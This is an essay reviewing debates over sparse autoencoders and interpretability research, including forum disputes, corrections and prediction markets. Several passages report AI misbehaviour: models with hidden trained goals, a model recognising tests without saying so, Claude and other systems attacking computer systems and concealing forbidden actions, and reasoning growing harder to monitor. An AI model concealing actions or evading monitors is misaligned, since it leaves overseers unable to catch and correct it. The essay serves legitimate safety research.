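Proxy tasks can test understanding as well as usefulness. One is to find a hidden goal that someone has trained into a model. Another is to test a prediction that follows from an explanation. For example, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply.

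This is close to what Casper had asked for in 2023, but he wanted researchers to show that interpretability could compete with other methods. The DeepMind team cared less about whether interpretability outperformed them. It said that its proposal was broader than mechanistic interpretability and that the name didn't matter.

### Do breakthroughs start with a plan?

One commenter on DeepMind's post was sceptical of this whole way of reasoning. The commenter argued that the most important scientific advances come from open-ended curiosity and that their uses are nearly impossible to know in advance. In the commenter's view, Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories, and they would have done even worse if they had considered only plans that might work within ten years.

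The commenter's larger complaint was that much of AI safety no longer aims to solve the problem of misaligned AI and settles for small reductions in risk. After pushback, the commenter added that pragmatic interpretability was more principled than the other work the complaint was about. Another commenter replied that nearly all progress comes from small improvements, and that many people don't believe safety requires a theory of intelligence from first principles.

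A third commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven most of the progress in AI that safety researchers now worry about. The first commenter disagreed about the history, saying that early AI researchers were trying to understand thinking and that deep learning put that work on hold because its results were easier to measure. The commenter worried that interpretability could go the same way, with researchers raising their scores on tasks without understanding more, but admitted that it is easy to make history fit a theory afterwards.

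Newton and Darwin are also a biased sample, because curious people who found nothing are forgotten. DeepMind's plan allows exploratory projects that start without a task, but the team aims to limit exploration to two weeks and then look for a task that can confirm the findings. The objection is strongest against that limit. Two weeks is enough time to notice something odd, but the theory of superposition took much longer to develop, and without it researchers would have had little reason to build SAEs.

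### A debugger for neural networks

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argued the other side that same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He said this was his own view, not necessarily his team's. The disagreement was friendly, and Nanda had commented on a draft.

Gao compared pragmatic methods to finding a software bug by adding print statements, which display a few values as the program runs. Each one reveals a little, and the picture that builds up can be misleading. A debugger lets the programmer stop the program and look at everything, and often shows that several assumptions were wrong at once. Gao thought this would matter most when a model's behaviour can't settle a question, such as whether the model is scheming. The comparison leaves out that a debugger shows variables somebody has already named. Nothing inside a network comes with a name, and SAEs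 were an attempt to supply names.

Gao's second argument was that future AI will probably be very different from today's, and that a safety method is more likely to keep working on a new kind of model if researchers understand it. Similarly, a programmer who knows why a program works may get some warning before it breaks, unlike one who fixed it by changing settings until it worked.

DeepMind's team had complained about a lack of feedback, but Gao thought ambitious research had good feedback if people used strict enough measures. One measure tests descriptions of features by predicting each feature's activations from its description alone, replacing the real activations with the predictions, and checking whether the model still works as well. Another, called causal scrubbing, tests an explanation of a circuit by swapping in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that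 this should make no difference. If the model's behaviour changes, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest measures that Gao's side could think of. Gao took this as a sign that there is plenty of room for progress. But researchers can't compare methods using a test that all of them fail, so they have to use weaker tests and make them stricter over time. This creates an incentive problem, because a paper that meets a higher standard will often have a less impressive result. Gao wanted the field to give more credit for rigour.

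### How small can a circuit be?

Gao's main evidence was work at OpenAI on sparse circuits. Researchers use an SAE to look for a sparse description of an existing model's activations, without changing the model. The OpenAI researchers instead trained new models with very few connections, so that each part interacts with only a few others. Gao compared the results with a well-known circuit from 2022 that explains how GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

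| | 2022 circuit | Sparse circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An existing one | New ones, trained to be sparse |
| Size of the circuit | Over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each | About half a dozen channels and neurons |
| Neurons | Not explained | Included |
| Value given to everything outside the circuit | Its average on prompts for the task | Its average on general training text |

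Two dozen heads with 64 channels each make 1,536 channels, about 250 times as many parts as in a typical sparse circuit. The last row also matters because averaging over the task's prompts can hide a circuit's missing parts. Suppose a channel outside the circuit has the value 5 whenever a text mentions two people and 0 otherwise. Every prompt for the task mentions two people, so the channel's average over those prompts is 5, and replacing its value with that average changes nothing. The circuit will seem complete even if it depends on that channel. The average over general text is much lower, so using that average instead would reveal the dependence.

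The comparison still gives the new method an advantage. The sparse circuits explain different behaviours of roughly similar complexity, and the models were built to be simple. Gao acknowledged that this makes the comparison harder, but guessed that researchers could extend the method to existing models. He also said that neurons picked at random from a sparse model are much less interpretable than those in the published circuits, which is the kind of gap between best and average cases that Casper had complained about.

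Gao didn't expect the method to work on the largest models. The next target was a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, released in 2018. Gao hoped studying it would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. One commenter wanted to start even smaller and understand one-layer models completely before moving on to two layers and then four.

### Is full understanding possible?

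A commenter asked Gao what "full understanding" meant and argued that each possible answer fails. If it means that one person can answer any question about a model, the goal is out of reach, because a model contains more detail about the world than anyone could hold in mind. Looking up only the details relevant to each question would not be enough to be certain of an answer, because the person would still need all the details to rule out some hidden structure elsewhere in the model that makes the answer wrong.

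Gao's side could settle for answers that are much more reliable than those from pragmatic methods. The commenter had once been hopeful about this but had become less so because of self-repair and because some attention heads work against the answer that the rest of the model promotes. The commenter also asked why that goal should be called ambitious, but still liked most of the research Gao described and thought much of it was more likely than other work to apply to future systems.

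Gao had already conceded in the post that full understanding might be impossible, but said the payoff was large enough to justify trying. Another commenter argued that pragmatic methods usually find a signal of bad behaviour and then use it to improve the model. This rewards the model for hiding the signal, which limits every such method. If researchers understood the cause, they could correct it directly, and it might be harder for the model to hide. On this view, ambitious research only has to get past the point where pragmatic methods stop working, even if it never reaches complete understanding.

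The same commenter thought "promising" should mean that a line of research could lead somewhere with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of help from AI, even if its current results look very limited. That is a fair description of long-term research, but hardly any result in the next few years would count against research judged this way. Greenblatt had raised this problem in 2023, when he distinguished between a plan that others can check and a rough intuition. Gao's sequence of interpretable models comes closer to a plan, though it has no dates.

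### Were neurons readable all along?

In late 2026, the ambitious side got unexpected support from Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped produce some of the evidence for superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that researchers had misread that evidence and could study a network's own neurons without an SAE. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a car detector in the image model InceptionV1 that seemed to spread its signal across unrelated dog neurons. They thought the model was storing the car there for later layers to read, but Cammarata now says that nothing in the model reads that combination of neurons.

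Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping the data and size the same, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were now easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons represented broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than the mix of unrelated things that superposition predicts.

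In a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons had one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. These figures depend on how many weak activations a researcher includes and on what counts as one job. Many apparently unrelated jobs had developed from one another. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warned against optimising a single score for cleanliness, and preferred to treat each neuron according to its role. This is a milder version of the worry that scores can replace understanding.

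*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), presents neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to describe. Its co-author Tom McGrath had said that DeepMind's decision to deprioritise SAEs confused him. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised the work and highlighted the finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its loss by only 2.9%. But testingthewaters also noted that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' private models, and recalled that the original purpose of interpretability was to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations.

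Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion about neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which they wrote as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. They looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and promotes the word "John" for both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

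*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) also tested neurons on the sort of practical tasks that SAEs had struggled with. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, a shortfall that earlier work had also found in SAEs. Unlike SAEs, neurons are already part of the model, so they need no extra training and introduce no reconstruction error. If these findings hold up, many of the faults in SAEs came from a step that researchers may not have needed. Neurons are only part of a language model, though, and being able to interpret individual neurons is still far from understanding the whole network.

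### Training models to explain models

A third group argued in a December 2025 Alignment Forum post that pragmatic researchers pay too little attention to how the parts of a network combine, and that the ambitious programme is indirect and may be impossible. They proposed training AI assistants to interpret networks.

The first step is to find a task that an assistant can do well only by learning about a model's internals, such as predicting what will happen if someone switches off a neuron. The second is to train the assistant on very many examples. The third is to force what it has learned into a form people can use. In one design, an encoder reduces the model's activations to a short list of concepts, and a decoder has to answer questions using only that list. The list is sparse so that people can inspect it, and it doesn't matter whether sparsity also undoes superposition. Training pushes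 the assistant to understand the whole model, so a person doesn't have to.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a related approach developed at Anthropic. Like an SAE, the system compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the middle stage is text instead of a set of latents. One copy of the language model turns the activation into a description, and another turns the description back into an activation. The researchers train the two copies together to make the rebuilt activation match the original. Kantamneni, who had found SAEs disappointing as probes, and Sam Marks, who had defended them, both worked on the system.

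In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed cases in which the model recognised that it was being tested but did not write this. In a benchmark where AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, agents with these descriptions did better than the baselines and could succeed even without the model's training data. Their success without that data answers one doubt about Anthropic's earlier audit, in which investigators could search the training data by meaning.

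Training rewards a description for helping the second copy rebuild the activation, not for being true or even readable, so a fluent description may contain errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods. They trained on reconstruction, the measure DeepMind regretted relying on, but tested the result on an audit, as DeepMind had recommended.

### Anthropic's new priorities

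Anthropic's interpretability team had done more than any other to make SAEs popular, and Gao had counted its circuit-tracing work among the ambitious programmes. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now focuses on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing what models do at different levels of detail.

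Lindsey's first reasons concern how much safety teams need interpretability. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful for catching such behaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

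In the update, the team partly accepts the critics' position. Full understanding is no longer its main aim, and its new horizon is 18 months, much shorter than the ten years in DeepMind's post. Much of what the team is now trying to do fits Casper's demand that interpretability be useful on real systems.

But an urgent need for interpretability doesn't imply that full understanding is impossible, and the update isn't a concession that studying a model's internals was a mistake. Segerie had expected to catch dangerous models by reading their written reasoning, but Lindsey wants better tools for reading activations because that reasoning may not stay reliable. The team is also continuing basic research on how models think and generalise, so it hasn't reduced interpretability to a set of detectors.

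## How did the forum treat its critics and their corrections?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved closer in 2025 to what Casper had asked for two years earlier, and Anthropic's did the same in 2026. Both teams had also learned from their own experiments, so these changes don't show that criticism on the forum persuaded them. But several disputes left a public record of who objected, who replied and who conceded.

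### The charge of safety washing

In *EIS XIII*, Casper graded Anthropic's May 2024 paper against his predictions. He also wrote that he had begun to wonder whether "safety washing" explained the company's interpretability research better than practical safety work did. He meant that the research might serve mainly to gain favor on social media, in the news and with governments. He asked readers to treat the post as a curt editorial.

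His evidence was mostly about publicity. He thought the paper's claims, such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", were much broader than its results. The paper also left out some earlier research on interpretability illusions, in which part of a network only seems to have a clear meaning, and he thought its method was prone to them. He wrote that peer review normally catches such problems, but that Anthropic didn't take part in it. The company and its staff promoted each new paper with similar enthusiastic posts. He also believed Anthropic had arranged a *New York Times* article to accompany this paper, though he said the article included helpful criticism.

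Casper thought this had contributed to a policy memo that dismissed the concerns of AI safety advocates on the grounds that researchers had solved interpretability.

A commenter identified the memo as the work of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, which had written that recent advances "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, If Anyone Builds It's online supplement to a book about the dangers of AI, reports that the firm made this claim to the US president in 2023 and later to the UK Parliament. The commenter replied that Anthropic had never said that. Its researchers had written that they weren't sure their method captured what they fundamentally cared about, and Chris Olah had told the *New York Times* that many challenges remained. The commenter blamed the investors for the error, and another commenter accused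 them of lying to governments.

Neel Nanda also rejected the claim, saying almost any machine-learning researcher should have known it was false. Another comment on Casper's post linked to an exchange in which two people connected with the claim admitted it was wrong. One was the programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter to the president and said he hadn't proofread it.

Casper called the objections "basically fair" and said he had no disagreements. He still thought it worth asking where people in government got the idea that interpretability was solved, and he expected sweeping claims in papers to be part of the answer. One commenter suggested that researchers write defensively so that others can't misuse their statements, but wasn't sure this would be worth the effort.

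The dates also weaken Casper's case. The investors first made their claim in 2023, so the May 2024 paper can't have prompted it. Anthropic's October 2023 paper might have, but it was about a one-layer model, and the investors didn't specify which advances they meant.

The rest of the evidence doesn't establish a motive either. A team that sincerely believed in SAEs would also have promoted its papers, and might have put off comparing SAEs with other methods. Critics could fairly complain about the missing comparisons, whatever the reason for them.

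One commenter's narrower complaint, which didn't depend on motives, was that people had systematically overrated the Anthropic team's work and that the team could do more to prevent this. Overrating seemed especially bad to this commenter in a field that aims to detect subtle and dangerous failures. Another commenter thought eye-catching results were important for getting people excited about interpretability. A third observed that hype attracts sharp criticism, which is a good way to find out what is wrong with the work.

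### What the moderators featured

LessWrong's moderators "curated" Casper's post, meaning they chose to feature it on the site. The moderator who announced this liked the habit of making predictions about future research. The moderator also thought it was worth repeating that interpretability wasn't yet useful in practice, because interpretability was one of the most popular and accessible kinds of technical safety work.

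The moderators later also curated DeepMind's post on its negative results. They praised it for reporting the results and explaining the larger change of direction that followed. They also chose to feature it because it seemed well calibrated about how far the team had changed its mind.

This gave prominence to material that Smith and colleagues had not considered a good fit for a paper, and that might otherwise have stayed inside the company. They reported, for example, that two changes to their fine-tuning procedure made no significant difference. Such null results are rarely enough for a paper, but they can keep another team from trying the same thing.

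Results published on the forum can still go unnoticed. In the thread where Marks posted his exchange with Nanda, another commenter recalled tests from a 2023 research programme. Linear probes had classified text very well, but mostly by relying on spurious correlations, and their directions didn't work for steering. The difference in means worked well for both classification and steering. The team had posted these results on LessWrong, but outside the forum they appeared only as one figure in a larger paper. The commenter thought in hindsight that the results should have received more attention. In 2025, a study by Wu and colleagues that also included SAEs found much the same difference between the two methods at steering.

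### A correction at the top of the page

After getting new results, Kantamneni and Engels retitled their optimistic LessWrong post and put a correction above the original text. They reversed their conclusion that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit, and withdrew the claim about the case studies that had excited them most. They kept the original text and gave the old title in a note, so readers can still see what they had believed.

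Anyone who follows an old link to the post now sees the correction first. Subhash and Josh also wrote a separate post about the negative results, so readers didn't have to look for them in an edited version of the old one.

The paper by Kantamneni and colleagues later appeared in the proceedings of ICML 2025, so only their negative result went through peer review. They had reversed their earlier positive conclusion because they ran a stronger comparison, and they announced the change on LessWrong in March, months before the conference.

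### Two prediction markets

Forecasts were another way to hold people to what they had said. In October 2024 Casper discussed a prediction market that Nanda had recently opened on whether, within a year, someone would use SAEs or another form of dictionary learning to beat the baselines on a downstream task. Traders put the chance at 63%. Casper thought the rules described exactly what would count as an impressive advance, and said he would bet on yes. He also inferred that Nanda and his collaborators were working on the problem themselves.

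Studies from the following year gave both sides some evidence. SAEs lost to baselines at probing, unlearning and steering, but they beat other methods at generating hypotheses about headlines and speeches. A question like this resolves yes after a single success, however many attempts fail. DeepMind's team was asking whether successes were common enough to justify the field's investment, so a trader could have been right to bet on yes while the team was right to move on.

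The other market, on Manifold, was about the ten accomplishments Casper had listed before Anthropic's May 2024 paper. It would resolve to yes if there was evidence by 26 May 2025 that researchers had publicly achieved at least eight of them. The model had to be about as good as Claude Sonnet, for example no more than 20 points behind it on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes.

The question reproduced Casper's list with the comparisons he had asked for. For example, an SAE that removed unforeseen abilities had to beat both distillation, in which one model learns to copy another, and an autoencoder without sparsity. Anthropic had already done the first three items, so a yes answer required five of the remaining seven.

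After the deadline, the market's creator presumed that this hadn't happened and gave people a few days to argue otherwise. The market resolved to no on 2 June. Only 18 people had traded on it, using the site's play money. The creator didn't publish a count, so the resolution doesn't show whether researchers had achieved none of the remaining items or four of them.

Casper's own forecasts were more informative because he gave each item a probability and graded them publicly. This also made them specific enough for Rohin Shah to criticise.

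### Looking back after a year

Every year LessWrong holds a Review to choose the posts that have held up best, and it features about fifty of them prominently on the site. Posts from 2024 became eligible at the end of 2025. An automatic message under many posts says the site hopes the Review judges lasting value better than karma, its voting system. The message also links to a prediction market on whether the post will be among the fifty.

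Lewis Smith reviewed his own 2024 post on the strong feature hypothesis. He thought its general argument was correct and that he had anticipated a shift away from treating latents as a model's true concepts. If anything, he wrote, he should have called the hypothesis wrong instead of saying that it could be wrong. He now thought the regress argument, that some knowledge must be tacit, probably ruled out any version of the hypothesis in which every feature has a single meaning a person can understand.

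In an earlier comment, Smith had admitted that he hedged because he didn't want to write a post called "here's why SAEs are doomed". A commenter objected when Chughtai and Bushnaq later used "doomed" in a title. Authors who expect that reaction have a reason to sound less sure than they are. Smith thought his post's politeness showed that he had expected most readers to agree with the hypothesis at first.

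Smith also thought his own post rambled, partly because he had imitated the conversational style of the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Ludwig Wittgenstein, and that it should have defined the view he was attacking more carefully. He thought this view had been very widespread but rarely spelled out, so the post might be most valuable as a record of what people used to believe.

He was unsure whether he had changed anyone's mind, and guessed that the shift was "probably mostly not" due to his post. He was also a lead author of DeepMind's negative results, so his influence is hard to separate from that of the experiments.

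### Insiders, votes and X

Most of the critics already worked in interpretability. This made the criticism better informed, since people such as Smith had spent months training and studying SAEs. It also meant that a few people had many roles. Nanda proposed the probing project, opened one of the prediction markets, co-wrote the probing paper and DeepMind's post, and then defended that post against Marks.

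In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga, a blogger outside the forum, attributed the popularity of SAEs largely to Nanda's charisma and the number of excitable young people he was mentoring. This is one person's impression, and the research itself also gave people reasons to be excited. But if it is even partly right, the later loss of enthusiasm may also have spread through personal influence, and researchers who changed their minds together would not have judged SAEs independently. One of Smith's readers had a related worry, that too many researchers were relying on the same methods, and wanted funders to support more varied teams.

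Outsiders could still get a reply. A commenter on Smith's post thought physics offered better analogies than philosophy, because physicists routinely choose between more and less explicit descriptions of the same material. Smith disagreed, saying that Dennett and Wittgenstein, like interpretability researchers, were trying to explain how something in a mind comes to represent a concept.

Votes are a poor substitute for review because they partly reflect how many people read a post, and a popular blogger has more readers. Among the posts listed as citing Casper's, Mowshowitz's broad commentary has 95 points, while Burget's closer reading of the same paper has 28. Another commenter complained that people arriving from Twitter were distorting the votes, and thought Anthropic's paper hadn't deserved so much attention.

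Some comments read more like a referee's report. The same commenter examined a latent for the risk of AI escaping human control and found passages that were clearly about that risk but barely activated it. One mentioned machines programmed to destroy all technology but their own. Anyone using the latent as an alarm might have to respond to every activation above zero, and could still miss cases. The commenter also asked why Anthropic hadn't checked whether changing its latents for flattery affected scores on a flattery benchmark. The commenter admitted to hand-picking the example and not reading the paper deeply.

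Important parts of the debate took place on X (formerly Twitter). The exchange between McGrath, Nanda, Conmy and Marks is on the forum only because Marks copied it there, and he indicated places where the thread continued. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a discussion of a paper on SAEs trained on random models, a commenter made one point by linking to a post by Leo Gao on X. The commenter conceded that the field might have gone wrong, but not for any reason given in the paper.

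Moving to the forum did help, because Marks and Rajamanoharan settled part of their disagreement in the longer comments there.

### What arguments changed and what experiments changed

Arguments on the forum mostly changed how people understood the dispute. Casper accepted that he had blamed Anthropic too readily for the investors' claim, and Marks realised that others had hoped for something he had never expected, but neither changed his mind about whether SAEs worked.

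Experiments had more effect on what researchers chose to do than arguments did. Kantamneni and Engels reversed their conclusion because of a better comparison. Conmy said he had done little work on mechanistic interpretability since his team's initial experiments. Nearly all the reasons Nanda listed for losing confidence in SAEs were failed tasks or faults researchers had found in trained SAEs. Smith's argument had been public for seven months when his team announced its decision, but the team justified that decision with experiments in its post.

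One reader of Smith's post had co-written a study in which steering worked poorly for many concepts, and took this as weak evidence that models don't represent those concepts as directions. The reader also said that just reading the post had made them more inclined to think that an agent's goals are tacit. The study had no test for tacit goals comparable to its steering tests.

The conclusions drawn from the experiments also depended on arguments about what they tested. Marks could accept the DeepMind team's measurements and still deny that they provided much evidence about SAEs.
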